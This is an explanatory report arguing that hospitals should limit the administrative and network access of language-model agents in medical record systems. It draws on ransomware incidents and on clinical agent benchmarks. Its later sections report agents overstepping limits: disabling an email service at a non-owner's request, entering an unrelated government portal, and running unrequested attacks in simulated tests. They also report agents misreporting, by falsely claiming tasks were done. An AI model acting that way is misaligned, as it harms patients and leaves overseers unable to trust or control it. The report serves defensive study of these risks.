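# Limiting the administrative and network access of language models in hospital record systems

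## Hospital record systems and the accounts that control them

An electronic medical record (EMR) system is the software and database where a hospital keeps its charts and orders, which include diagnoses, notes, laboratory results, prescriptions, and the instructions staff carry out based on them. Many sources call it an electronic health record (EHR) system. Hospitals have begun to connect these systems to language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text. Hospitals use them to summarise long charts, draft notes and prepare orders for a clinician to sign.

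Any connection between a language model and a hospital record system requires some access, and somebody has to decide how much. At one extreme, the model may receive the text of a single chart and return a paragraph. At the other, software may use the root account, which can read, change or delete anything on a server, to run any command the model writes. Many kinds of administrative rights fall between these extremes. These are rights to change the system itself, including its accounts, permissions, settings and logs, rather than to use it. Whether a model should have any of them depends on how hospitals build their record systems and on what each account can do.

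### The layers of an installation

Epic makes one of the most widely used hospital record systems, which this section uses as an example. Other vendors name the parts differently, but their systems have similar layers.

Clinicians see only the top layer, the clinical application. OHSU (2023), a university hospital in Oregon, describes a program named Hyperspace as the main screen where its clinicians enter health information. The database lies beneath the application. According to *Epic architecture*, a guide by the storage company NetApp for engineers who install the hardware, all the Epic software in an installation shares one patient-centred database. The database runs on servers that use AIX or Linux. On these Unix-family operating systems, the account with total control is called "root".

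The hospital keeps several copies of the live database. A standby server takes over if the hardware fails, a read-only copy serves reports, and a disaster-recovery copy commonly runs at a distant site. NetApp notes that staff can switch any of these servers to accept changes if the hospital needs it to keep working. Because the copies follow the live database, they protect against hardware failure but much less against a wrong instruction, such as a deletion, which is copied along with everything else. The hospital therefore also needs backups, which hold older versions of the data, ideally where the accounts that run the live system can't reach them. *Contingency Planning* (2024), a US government self-assessment guide for hospitals, treats occasional loss of the record system as inevitable.

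Hospitals also extract the data for analysis. At OHSU, the live database, Chronicles, updates in real time. A reporting database, Clarity, updates every night, and a data warehouse then loads from Clarity. Staff who have access to these databases and know SQL, the standard language for database queries, can read patients' data without opening the clinical application.

A hospital may keep all these servers on its own premises or rent them from a cloud provider. MikeL (2025), writing for Microsoft in *Microsoft Azure continues to expand scalability for Healthcare EHR Workloads*, claimed that the company's cloud could now host 96% of Epic's customers. This is a seller's claim about capacity and doesn't show how many hospitals have moved. A hospital that rents its servers has an additional powerful account, which controls the rental and can switch the servers off.

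Laboratories and imaging departments run their own systems, which exchange messages with the record system. Many of the messages follow HL7, a family of standards for health data. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Radiology/Nuclear Medicine 5.0 HL7 Interface Specification* (2019), for example, covers messages between the department's record system, commercial image archives and dictation systems. An interface engine connects the systems; iNTERFACEWARE, which sells one, describes it as a central hub that receives, routes and sends the messages. The engine often has to translate them as well. When HHIC, an organisation that collected laboratory data from hospitals, asked for version 2.5.1 of HL7, some hospitals could not send HL7 at all and the rest could manage only version 2.3. Whoever configures the translation can affect the results clinicians later read without changing the database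 directly.

A central user directory, often Microsoft's Active Directory, lists staff accounts and computers and checks people's passwords when they sign in. *Technical Volume 2*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for medium and large healthcare organisations, advises connecting systems to such a directory as far as possible, because staff can then manage and end everyone's access from one place. Anyone who controls the directory therefore has some power over every system that relies on it. The network connects the servers to ward computers, medical devices and the outside world, and its switches and firewalls determine which machines each one can reach.

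The audit log records who did what in the system, and when. Epic's documentation for outside developers quotes the US certification rule, which requires health software to record actions on health information, changes to users' privileges and changes to the status of the log itself, each with its date and time. The application writes this log as people use the software, so someone who alters the database's files directly may leave no entry in it, unless the hospital also logs activity on the server.

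### The several powers called "admin"

HHS's *Privileged User Compromise* (2024), a briefing for the health sector, lists domain administrators, server administrators, root, system administrators and local administrators as examples of privileged accounts. These accounts confer different powers, although people may call any of them "the admin account" in conversation. The accounts used to manage the record system itself also confer different powers.

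| Account | What it governs | Something its holder can do that the holder of the account in the row above cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Patients' charts, through the application | (Starting point: read charts, write notes, sign orders) |
| EMR application administrator | The application's users, roles and settings | Widen another user's rights in the application |
| Database administrator | The stored data | Change records directly, without the application's screens and checks |
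| Root | One server | Delete the database's files, and the server's own logs |
| Domain administrator | The central directory and the computers that belong to it | Reset passwords across the hospital |
| Network administrator | Switches, firewalls and remote connections | Cut a department off, or open a path to the internet |
| Service account | Whatever its program has permission to do | Go on working with nobody signed in |

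The accounts in the table do not form a strict hierarchy. A network administrator may be unable to open any patient's chart. Root access on one server gives no authority over the directory, and a domain administrator may have no access to the Linux machine that holds the patient database, unless the hospital has also connected that machine to the directory. A request for "admin access" is therefore too vague unless it names the system, the account and the action. It could refer to a local administrator account, the most limited kind, which can install software on one workstation.

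Hospitals already protect some of these accounts more carefully than others. *Privileged Access Management* (2024), a guide from Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share security information, includes a sample ranking of accounts by risk. System and network administrators make up Tier Zero, the highest-risk group. Some system administrators and the application administrators come next, and the people who administer medical devices may fall in Tier Two. A Tier Zero administrator works only from a dedicated workstation that has no email or web browser and is frequently wiped, and software records the session. HHS's technical guidance adds that an IT administrator should have at least two accounts, one for ordinary work and one for administration, because reading email under a privileged account may let an attacker take over that account. A hospital that connected a model to the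 same accounts under looser rules would be giving up precautions it applies to trained employees.

Software that connects a model to a record system often runs under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and has its own standing permissions. Programs such as backup software and interface engines use these accounts at any hour. Health-ISAC estimates that a hospital might have hundreds or thousands of them. Several administrators commonly share an account's password, and signing in typically doesn't require a second factor, such as a code or a hardware key. According to HHS's briefing, organisations in general, not hospitals specifically, often have two to three times as many privileged accounts as employees.

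The term "service account" doesn't indicate how much access an account has. It may only read a queue of messages, or it may have the same permissions as an administrator or root, as HHS pointed out in a January 2026 newsletter. The newsletter gives the example of a backup program that creates a privileged account with a default password when it is installed. The organisation later switches to another product and uninstalls the old one, but the account remains on the system, unnoticed and with its privileges intact. A hospital that tries out a model and then drops it could leave a similar account behind.

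### What turns a language model into an agent

A language model by itself is a large file of numbers and a program that uses them to continue a text, one piece at a time. It cannot open a chart because it has no account and no connection to the database. If a nurse pastes in a discharge summary and asks for a shorter one, the model only produces text on a screen.

A language model can do much more when other software acts on the text it produces. Suppose a physician asks an assistant for a patient's latest potassium result. The software around the model passes on the question along with a description of the available tools, one of which fetches laboratory results. The model then outputs a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool, the patient and the test. The software presents its own credentials to the record system (a password, key or token that proves its identity), collects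 the result and adds it to the model's input. The model may then produce an answer for the physician, or another tool call if the result is missing or puzzling. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop like this, so that the result of one call affects what happens next.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition of an agent in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*. They counted a system as an agent if it worked in repeated steps where earlier output influenced later ones, called outside tools or databases, kept memory from step to step, or divided the work among several components. Putting a medical question to a general-purpose model did not qualify. Like the narrower definition, theirs concerns the design of the system rather than the abilities of the model, so the same model can be a plain summariser in one department and an agent in another.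 They found 223 studies that met their criteria, and judged that most of this research still took place on benchmarks and in controlled evaluations. Some of the agents in the survey write database queries, and a mistake in a query can select the wrong patients.

The model holds no rights in this process. The record system checks the credential that the software presents, and it would accept the same credential from a program with no model in it. Suppose the model outputs a request to delete a note. The request fails if the software's credential permits only reading, but the same request deletes the note if the software passes it on with a database administrator's credential. Giving a model administrator access therefore means giving an administrator's credentials to a program that acts on the model's output. That program can have its own checks, such as offering the model only a few tools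 or waiting for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible. But somebody has to code those checks correctly, and when they fail, the credential's permissions determine how much damage is possible.

### Four ways of connecting a model

The simplest way for a hospital to connect a language model to its records is through a feature built into the vendor's EMR. The vendor's software gathers the relevant part of the chart, sends it to a model and shows the result on the clinician's usual screen. Epic's Agent Factory, which is for building agents within Epic's software, is one example. The feature typically works within the clinician's session and under the clinician's account, though the vendor may add service accounts for background jobs such as preparing summaries overnight. The hospital has few credentials to hand out, but it depends heavily on the vendor's choices about what the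 feature can do.

An outside application can instead read and write EMR data through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format and web interface for such access. The connection between OpenAI's ChatGPT and Epic is an example. Through FHIR, an application can request a specific item, such as a patient's list of allergies, without a login on the database server. According to Epic's documentation, the developer registers the application and receives separate identifiers for testing and for live use. A hospital employee with the "Purchase Apps" permission then downloads the application's record into the hospital's systems, although applications that meet certain criteria synchronise automatically. The hospital's server can then authorise the interfaces listed in that record. Once the developer has marked the record ready for live use, it can no longer be edited, and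 any change requires a new registration.

An outside application may act for a clinician who has signed in, within limits the hospital sets, or it may sign in with its own key and no user present, which effectively gives it a service account. Epic recommends OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting a program limited access without giving it a user's password, and warns that other methods typically cannot restrict access as precisely. Epic also states that it does not verify the safety or practices of the developers who register, which leaves that judgement to the hospital.

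Some agents need no special interface because they operate the screen. Software sends the model screenshots of the desktop, the model outputs a place to click or text to type, and the software carries out the action. The agent works through the user's own account, so it can do everything the user can do in the record system and elsewhere on that desktop, including in email and shared folders. The audit log will normally show each action under the user's name, since the record system receives the same clicks either way. If the user has local administrative rights on the workstation, the agent has them too. HHS's technical guidance recommends against giving ordinary accounts these rights in any case, because they make the machine more vulnerable to malicious software.

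An agent with a command line works directly on a server. A command line is a text interface in which an administrator types instructions to the operating system, such as to list files, restart a program or copy a database. The model writes the commands and the software runs them, usually under a service account but sometimes under root, when a task such as installing an update requires it. A command line has no list of permitted requests like the one that limits a FHIR application, so the agent can combine commands in ways that nobody anticipated. It is limited only by the account's permissions, and root has permission to do everything on that server.

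## What administrative rights over a hospital's systems can reach

The case against giving a language model administrative rights starts with the damage those rights make possible, whoever holds them. If someone makes a mistake with an administrator's account, or takes it over, the damage can affect the whole hospital and spread before anyone reacts. The hospital can also lose the means to notice or undo the damage. If errors were sure to stay small, a hospital could tolerate a fairly unreliable model in an administrator's role.

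### Reach and its four parts

A credential's reach is the set of records and systems that someone could affect by misusing it, and the actions they could take. Reach depends on permissions, not intentions, so it is the same whether a careful employee, a thief or a program holds the credential. It is also much wider than ordinary use, since a database administrator may look at only a dozen tables in a week but be able to delete every table in the database.

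Reach has four parts:

- **Confidentiality:** whose information the holder can read or copy.
- **Integrity of the chart:** which entries the holder can change, so that clinicians act on something false, such as an allergy list with an allergy missing.
- **Availability of care:** which systems the holder can stop, and which treatments stop with them.
- **Evidence in the logs:** which records of activity the holder can alter, delete or switch off, and so how much of the other damage the hospital can later trace.

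A credential's reach can differ greatly across the four parts. A read-only login to a hospital's reporting database may expose every patient's history but cannot change prescriptions. A network administrator's account can cut off access to many systems but often exposes few patient records. Root access on the database server covers all four parts, unless the hospital sends copies of the server's logs elsewhere. A domain administrator can often gain the same access by resetting the password of someone who has it. The claim is therefore strongest for root and domain administrator accounts, and much weaker for a local administrator account on one workstation.

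### The attack on Ireland's health service

In May 2021 criminals used Conti, a type of ransomware, to disable most of the computer systems of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public health services. Ransomware encrypts files so that their owner cannot read them without a key. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned, traces how far the intruders got with stolen administrator accounts.

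The attack began on 18 March, when an employee opened an Excel file attached to a deceptive email and the file installed malicious software on their workstation. The workstation's antivirus program had not been updated for over a year. The intruders first broke into the HSE's servers on 7 May, and over the next five days they entered the systems of seven hospitals. Investigators found that the intruders had gained control of 26 domain administrator accounts and two "enterprise admin" accounts, which control a whole group of linked directories.

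The network's design helped the attackers. It was largely "flat", with few internal barriers, because the HSE wanted staff to reach their applications easily. Many of the directories also had trust relationships with one another. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, explains that such a trust lets users who have signed in to one domain use the systems of another. PwC added that nobody had mapped which systems the administrators' permissions covered.

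The intruders ran the ransomware at about 01:00 on 14 May. Hospitals began to report encrypted systems at 02:50, and the HSE declared a critical incident at 04:41. Investigators later found encrypted files on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations. These counts are minimums because staff had already rebuilt or restored some machines. HSE managers estimated that the attack had encrypted 80% of their systems.

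That morning the HSE switched off all its systems and disconnected the national network from the internet. The shutdown, rather than the ransomware, therefore caused some of the lost service. PwC still judged it the most pragmatic choice, because the HSE could not realistically isolate only the affected parts of such an open network. An organisation that can't tell how far an intruder has got may have to shut down every system the intruder could have reached.

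On the first morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, and some hospitals could not open the treatment plans of cancer patients who were partway through a course. Four maternity hospitals lost access to their electronic records. Staff carried handwritten laboratory forms back and forth. One surgeon phoned a GP to ask where a patient was, although the patient had already had the operation. Emergency care continued. PwC could not establish how much harm patients suffered, because many records from the period were incomplete and the pandemic was disrupting care at the same time.

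The intruders also posted samples of stolen data online. Hospitals gave some patients temporary record numbers, and months later staff were still matching paper notes to electronic charts, so a clinician might open a chart that was missing recent care. The ransomware encrypted the server that collected antivirus alerts. Nobody could recover it, so the HSE could not work out which warnings the server had received before the attack. An outside firm reconstructed much of the intrusion with its own software.

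Recovery was slow even though the attackers released a working key within a week. After one month the HSE had decrypted 47% of its servers. By 21 September it had recovered all its servers and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. The Comptroller and Auditor General reported that restoring service took 130 days, after the intrusion had gone undetected for 57 days.

Weaknesses other than the administrator accounts also contributed. PwC found high-risk gaps in 25 of the 28 controls that it considers most effective against ransomware. The antivirus software detected a common attack tool on six servers on 7 May, but the HSE did not follow up properly. Ireland's Department of Health and one hospital acted on warnings and prevented most or all of the encryption on their own systems. The HSE's vaccination system, which ran in the cloud and apart from the main network, also escaped encryption, which suggests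 that network isolation can protect a system. A better-defended health service would probably have lost less even if the attackers had stolen the same accounts.

The attack shows what administrative rights allow, but it is not evidence of how language models behave, since the people who carried it out wanted to do damage and had eight weeks to prepare. A model with an administrator's account would still start from a more dangerous position in one respect. The Irish intruders had to acquire their privileges and set off alarms while doing so. A model that receives its account from the hospital skips that stage, and security software may treat its actions as legitimate because the account is legitimate.

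### The attack on a Mississippi medical centre

The University of Mississippi Medical Center (UMMC) suffered a ransomware attack on 19 February 2026. Its vice chancellor, LouAnn Woodward, told reporters that staff had taken down all IT systems as a precaution (Lyngaas, 2026, *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi*). UMMC closed all 35 clinics and cancelled elective procedures, but its hospitals and emergency rooms stayed open, with staff working on paper. The Associated Press interviewed a man with lymphoma who had driven three hours for chemotherapy and found the clinic shut (2026, *Mississippi hospital system closes all clinics after ransomware attack*).

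UMMC told its staff in a *Cyberattack Update* that it did not yet know the extent of the infiltration and that its internal network and wi-fi were still down. It later began resetting staff passwords in phases, according to another *Cyberattack Update*. This precaution makes sense if intruders might have reached the central directory, but it doesn't prove that they did. Dilworth (2026) reports in *Months after UMMC cyberattack, questions persist about patient data and systems improvements* that the cancellations lasted nine days and that, as of April, the medical centre was still trying to determine what data the attackers had seen or taken.

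Woodward warned in March, in UMMC's *VC Notes Archive* (2026), that a full forensic picture might take months or longer. Until investigators publish one, the Mississippi attack is good evidence of what a hospital loses when its systems go down, but it doesn't establish which accounts the attackers needed to cause the outage.

### Comparing reach with the error rate

A simple calculation shows why a model's reach deserves at least as much attention as its accuracy. The figures are illustrative assumptions, not measured error rates for clinical agents.

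Suppose that a system takes 2,000 actions a day and that one action in 10,000 is harmful. It then takes 0.2 harmful actions a day, or one every five days on average. To estimate the possible damage, multiply that figure by the number of patients within the credential's reach:

*patients affected per day = actions per day × chance that an action is harmful × patients within reach*

The table compares three credentials. It assumes a ward of 30 patients and, for now, that each harmful action affects every patient the credential can reach. A patient affected by several actions is counted once for each action.

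| What the credential covers | Patients within reach | Average affected per day, at 1 harmful action in 10,000 | Average affected per day, at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open chart | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| One ward | 30 | 6 | 0.6 |
| The whole database | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |

A database of a million patients is plausible. Luminis Health, a Maryland hospital system that criminals attacked in August 2026, serves 1.8 million, according to *Here's what Luminis Health won't say about its cyberattack* (Hutzell, 2026).

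Making the system ten times more accurate cuts the figure for the whole database from 200,000 to 20,000. Limiting the system to one ward, with no change in accuracy, cuts it to 6. To reach 6 through accuracy alone, the system with the database credential could take only one harmful action in about 333 million. At 2,000 actions a day, that is about one every 450 years, so no hospital trial could run long enough to confirm it.

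The table overstates the damage of a typical error, since most mistakes made with a database credential would probably affect only a few records. If instead one harmful action in 1,000 affected the whole database and the rest affected a single patient each, the average would fall to about 200 patients a day, still a thousand times the figure for one open chart. Staff would see small errors every few days and wrongly conclude that the system's mistakes were manageable, although an error affecting every patient would occur on average once in about 14 years.

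All of this assumes that harmful actions are accidents that happen at a steady rate. An attacker who takes over the account would choose a harmful action deliberately. The model's accuracy then offers no protection, and the possible damage depends on which systems the credential can reach and what it can do there.

Accuracy still matters, because one wrong order can kill a patient. Even with the narrowest credential in the table, the imaginary system takes 73 harmful actions a year, and cutting its error rate tenfold would reduce that to about seven. A hospital can reduce both the error rate and the reach of a credential, and the benefits multiply. But the hospital can set the reach itself and test whether the limit holds, while the error rate depends on a model it usually did not build and on the text that model receives.

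### Whether backups make the damage reversible

One argument for tolerating wide administrative access is that hospitals keep backups, so any damage is temporary. If an administrator, whether a person or a language model, deleted the database, staff would restore the previous day's copy and the hospital would lose only a day's entries.

Hospitals can recover from an attack without the attackers' help, sometimes within days. In October 2026 an attack forced the University of New Mexico's health centre to divert ambulances on a Monday. By Wednesday the centre reported that all its facilities were fully functional and that it had paid no ransom (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*). Officials in Mississippi also denied paying a ransom (SuperTalk Mississippi, 2026, *No ransom was paid in response to February cyberattack*).

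An account that controls both the live database and its backups can destroy both. In the ransomware attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), some of the online backups were encrypted, and staff had copied data to offline tape only periodically. PwC concluded that the HSE achieved a full recovery only because the attackers provided the decryption key. It advised all organisations to keep backups offline, or at least "verified as inaccessible to attackers with full control of production IT". Similarly, a backup protects against a language model's actions only if the model's credentials cannot be used to access it.

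Deletion can also be worse than encryption, because no key can reverse it. Anubis, a criminal group, reportedly claimed an attack on Signature Healthcare in Massachusetts in April 2026. *Cyberattack continues to disrupt operations at Signature Healthcare* (Hughes, 2026) cites the security company SOCRadar, which reports that the group's software has a "wipe mode" that permanently overwrites files. Signature Healthcare has not confirmed that Anubis was responsible. If an agent mistakenly ran a delete command as root, the damage would be more like that of the wipe mode than Conti's encryption, because no key could recover the files.

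Small changes to records are harder to notice than the loss of a whole database. A program that drops one line from some patients' medication lists may go undetected for months, and each new backup then preserves the error. To repair the records, staff need to know when the changes began and which charts they affected. Staff get this information from the logs, so an account that can alter both the charts and the logs can make even an intact backup hard to use.

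Backups cannot undo the theft of private data. *Cookeville Medical Center Notifies Patients After July 2025 Ransomware Attack* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that intruders got into the files of Cookeville Regional Medical Center in Tennessee in July 2025, and that the hospital began mailing letters to the people affected in April 2026. The breach affected 337,917 people, and the files may have included Social Security numbers and treatment details. The hospital offered a year of identity theft protection, but it cannot make the information private again. The HSE obtained a High Court order against anyone sharing its stolen data, but some of the data still appeared on the dark web.

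Restoring records also cannot reverse treatment that was given or missed. Suppose a faulty command removes penicillin allergies from a set of charts on a Wednesday, and staff restore Tuesday's copy on Thursday. The allergy lists are correct again, but allergic patients may have been given penicillin in between. Similarly, the Irish hospitals could reschedule the radiotherapy sessions that patients missed, but could not give them on the days they were due.

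## How often models act wrongly or beyond their task

The argument against administrative rights also needs the premise that language models sometimes do the wrong thing even when nobody is attacking them, because wide access would be less worrying if they almost never misused it. People can mislead a model too, by hiding instructions in the text it reads, but the premise doesn't depend on such attacks.

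A wrong action is a mistake within the task, such as a potassium order at ten times the correct dose. Overreach is an action outside the task, such as deleting an old allergy entry when the physician asked only for a potassium order. The deletion is overreach even if the entry was out of date.

Narrow permissions work much better against overreach than against mistakes within the assigned task. An agent that orders potassium doesn't need permission to delete allergies, so the hospital can withhold it. But a credential that allows the correct potassium order will usually also allow the wrong dose. Researchers have mostly studied the two failures separately. Tests of clinical agents measure how many tasks a model completes correctly, while most of the evidence on overreach comes from security research outside hospitals.

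### Short tasks in a test record system

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first benchmarks for agents that work in medical records. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading. Two physicians wrote the 300 tasks, which include finding a patient's latest magnesium result, recording a blood pressure and ordering a referral. Half the tasks require a change to the record, and the rest only require reading it. The benchmark's FHIR server holds about 785,000 entries from the de-identified records of 100 patients.

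The model receives an instruction, some context such as the date and the hospital's codes, and a list of nine functions. It then has up to eight rounds, and in each it outputs a request to read, a request to write or a final answer. One task is to check a patient's potassium and order replacement potassium if the level is below 3.5. The dose is 10 milliequivalents for every 0.1 below 3.5, so a result of 3.2 calls for 30 milliequivalents.

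The benchmark's software sends read requests to the server and returns the results, but it never sends write requests. It only checks that each write request has a valid format, then tells the model that the write succeeded. A grading program later compares the request with rules for that task. The researchers chose this design because the server takes about 90 seconds to start, and they would have had to restart it after every task that changed a record. The score therefore measures whether the model wrote the correct request but does not show whether a record system would have accepted it.

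In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.67% of the tasks. It succeeded on 85% of those that only required reading and 54% of those that required a change. Some failures were trivial. A model that answered "5.4%" instead of "5.4" failed the task, just as it would have for giving a wrong dose.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Cura 1T* that a healthcare model from the company Actava AI completed 94.0% of the tasks, compared with 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. An intermediate version that the company trained only for these tasks reached 97.3%, but the released model also had to perform well on other healthcare benchmarks. Actava AI produced these figures itself, using a running FHIR server and different software around the model, so some of the improvement since 2025 may come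 from the test setup.

Chen and colleagues also examined the errors of Kimi-K2.6, the general-purpose model from which they built Cura. The model often identified the right clinical action but produced a request that the server rejected because a field was missing, a code was wrong or the contents didn't match the instruction. A rejected order does less damage than a wrong one if somebody notices that the order was never placed.

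A score of 94% means 18 failures in 300 tasks. The calculation in the previous section assumed a far lower rate, one harmful action in 10,000, and a benchmark of this size could not confirm such a rate even if a model made no mistakes at all. When a system completes *n* independent tasks without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that

*true failure rate < about 3 ÷ n*

If a model completes 300 tasks without a mistake, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. To support a claim that it fails at most once in 10,000 tasks, it would need to complete about 30,000 without a mistake. The benchmark's tasks are also variations on ten templates, so a hospital would learn less from 300 successes on them than from 300 successes on unrelated tasks.

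### Longer clinical work

Most MedAgentBench tasks take only a few steps. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer work. Its 100 tasks are adapted from real electronic consultations, in which a specialist reads the chart and answers a primary care doctor's question in writing. The tasks cover 21 specialties and take an average of 27 tool calls, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed them. Here the server carries out the agent's write requests, and grading programs then check which orders the record contains.

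In one task, a patient with adrenal insufficiency, whose body makes too little of certain hormones, reports worsening fatigue. The agent has to find the current hormone dose and recent results, judge whether the dose is adequate, propose a new one, create a cardiology referral, plan for the case where symptoms persist, and write everything up. It completes the task only if it passes all six of these checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.6 passed two in an attempt that Liu and colleagues published as an example.

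GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models, completing 46.3% of tasks on an average run. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7%, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the strongest model with openly available weights, completed 18.7%. Each model attempted every task three times, and GPT-5.5 succeeded all three times on only 28% of tasks.

A failed task is not necessarily dangerous. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely failed by reaching an outright wrong conclusion. More often they left out a detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Across all models, about half the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, and about a fifth concerned carrying out the decision. When the two leading models failed to carry out a decision, they most often wrote the right order in the note but never created it in the record. A doctor who read such a note could easily believe that the patient's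 test had been ordered.

The software around a model also affects its results. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on the PhysicianBench tasks, with and without an added layer that gathers evidence, tracks progress and verifies changes to the record. The layer raised the estimated chance of at least one success in three tries from 38% to 45% for GPT-5.5 and from 2% to 15% for Kimi K2.7 Code, but lowered it slightly for Qwen3.7-Max. A hospital therefore can't take a model's error rate from a published ranking, because the hospital's software will differ from the researchers'.

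Benchmark instructions set out what the agent has to do, but a hospital's physicians will not phrase their requests that way. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 324 four-turn conversations for *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, in which a physician's later requests depend on what came before, with phrases such as "given all this". The assistant has to work out what the physician means and decide whether to consult the record or ask the patient. They concluded that leading models remained unreliable at this kind of work.

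### Five runs of the same request

A model may also produce different orders when given the same request twice. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran each of 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times with identical inputs. The tasks were of kinds that can require a change to the record. They compared the orders rather than the grades.

They used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, in compressed versions that run on a single consumer graphics card. A hospital that could not send patient data outside could run such models on its own machines. The researchers tested each model at a temperature setting of 0.05, which allows very little randomness in the choice of each piece of text, and at 0.7, which allows a good deal more. They made 1,000 runs in total.

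The table gives the results for each model and temperature. A task counts as an "ordering group" if the model produced an order in at least one of five runs.

| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering groups, out of 50 tasks | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Groups whose orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Groups with an order on some runs only | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
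| Groups whose clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Average share of runs that passed | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

At the higher temperature, Llama's orders differed within all 43 groups of five runs. In 26 groups, the model output an order on some runs and none on others. In 28, the clinical content differed, such as the code for a test, a recorded value or a dose. The usual score did not reflect much of this variation, because the grader failed all five runs in 22 of the 43 groups.

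Some differences that look like formatting would matter in a working hospital. On some runs the model sent an order to the server's address for that type of order, and on others to the server's general address. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent an identical order to both, the server created the order at the specific address but refused it at the general one. The benchmark had not alerted the model to the problem because it reports success for any write request in a valid format.

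These results don't show how often a hospital's agent would vary. Both models were small and compressed, and they failed most of the tasks. The benchmark executed none of their orders. In every group of five runs where a model's orders varied, at least one run failed, so the study doesn't show inconsistency on tasks that a model reliably completes. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that a leading model might not show any of this inconsistency. They also note that a second version of MedAgentBench no longer makes the model write out each server request itself, a requirement that caused many of the failures they saw.

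Stronger models also vary from run to run. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of PhysicianBench tasks in an average run but 28% in all three runs, so it often completed a task once and failed it another time. A hospital that gets the right order in one trial can't assume that it will get the same order the next day.

Removing the randomness by setting the temperature to zero helps, but may not be enough. The two small models then produced identical text every time if the computer handled one request at a time. When it handled other requests simultaneously, four of twelve test settings produced more than one version of the text. A hospital system that serves many clinicians at once would usually handle requests simultaneously.

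### Actions outside the task

None of these clinical tests gave a model root access or an administrator's account. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) came closer. It tested several agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, an email account, a chat channel and an unrestricted command line, and some could run commands with root permissions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks and were encouraged to try to break them.

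In one case, a participant who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After more requests, it offered to reset its whole email setup, asked the participant to confirm, and went ahead. The reset cut the agent off from its mail, and its owner had to reinstall the software. The email remained on the provider's server, although the agent had reported that the secret was gone.

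Each part of this incident would matter in an administrator's job. The agent was asked to delete one message, but it disabled a service. It asked for confirmation from someone with no authority over the account. Its report was false, and staff who rely on an agent's reports would have had no reason to check. Shapira and colleagues describe several other cases in which an agent reported that it had finished a task, but the state of the system contradicted the report. Agents also gave people other than their owners 124 email records in one case and a message containing a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in another.

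The agents refused some harmful requests, including one to help send emails under a false identity. They also tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Because the participants were trying to cause failures, the study is weak evidence of how agents behave when nobody is trying to make them fail. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do.

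One case outside the laboratory occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held no patient records. A single incident can't establish a rate without a count of how often similar agents kept to their tasks. But it shows that an agent can enter a government health system that it has no legitimate reason to enter.

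The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had acted outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of simulated runs. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) explains that in those runs the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the exercise. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%.

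The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off and used only simulated targets. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how often an assistant that drafts discharge letters would attack another system. It is more relevant to an agent with a command line and a powerful account, which would have the means to act outside its task. Even for such an agent, working safeguards might lower the figure considerably.

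### Whether better models will remove the problem

The best published failure rate on MedAgentBench fell from about 30% to 6% in a year and a half, although the test conditions changed. A hospital executive might argue that if progress continues, the hospital could soon trust a model with an administrator's account.

Newer models take fewer wrong actions on short, well-specified tasks, and a hospital that rejected every use of models because of scores from 2025 would be relying on outdated evidence. Progress on harder work is uneven. *KlinikeBench* (2026) reports results for 31 models on 333 tasks. To pass a task, a model must reach the correct diagnosis, ask all the necessary questions and take a complete set of clinical actions. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate, 29.4%, compared with 24.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 3.9% for GPT-4o. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached the correct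 diagnosis about nine times in ten but completed the clinical actions in fewer than half the tasks. GPT-5.4, an older model, completed the actions in 53.2% of tasks, compared with 39.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

Ability also varies with the type of work. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) gave six leading agents one attempt at each of 75 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed all 11 tasks that involved building a prediction model from health data, but no agent passed more than three of the ten CT tasks or two of the ten MRI tasks. A high score in one type of work is therefore poor evidence of ability in another, and none of these benchmarks tests the work of a database or network administrator.

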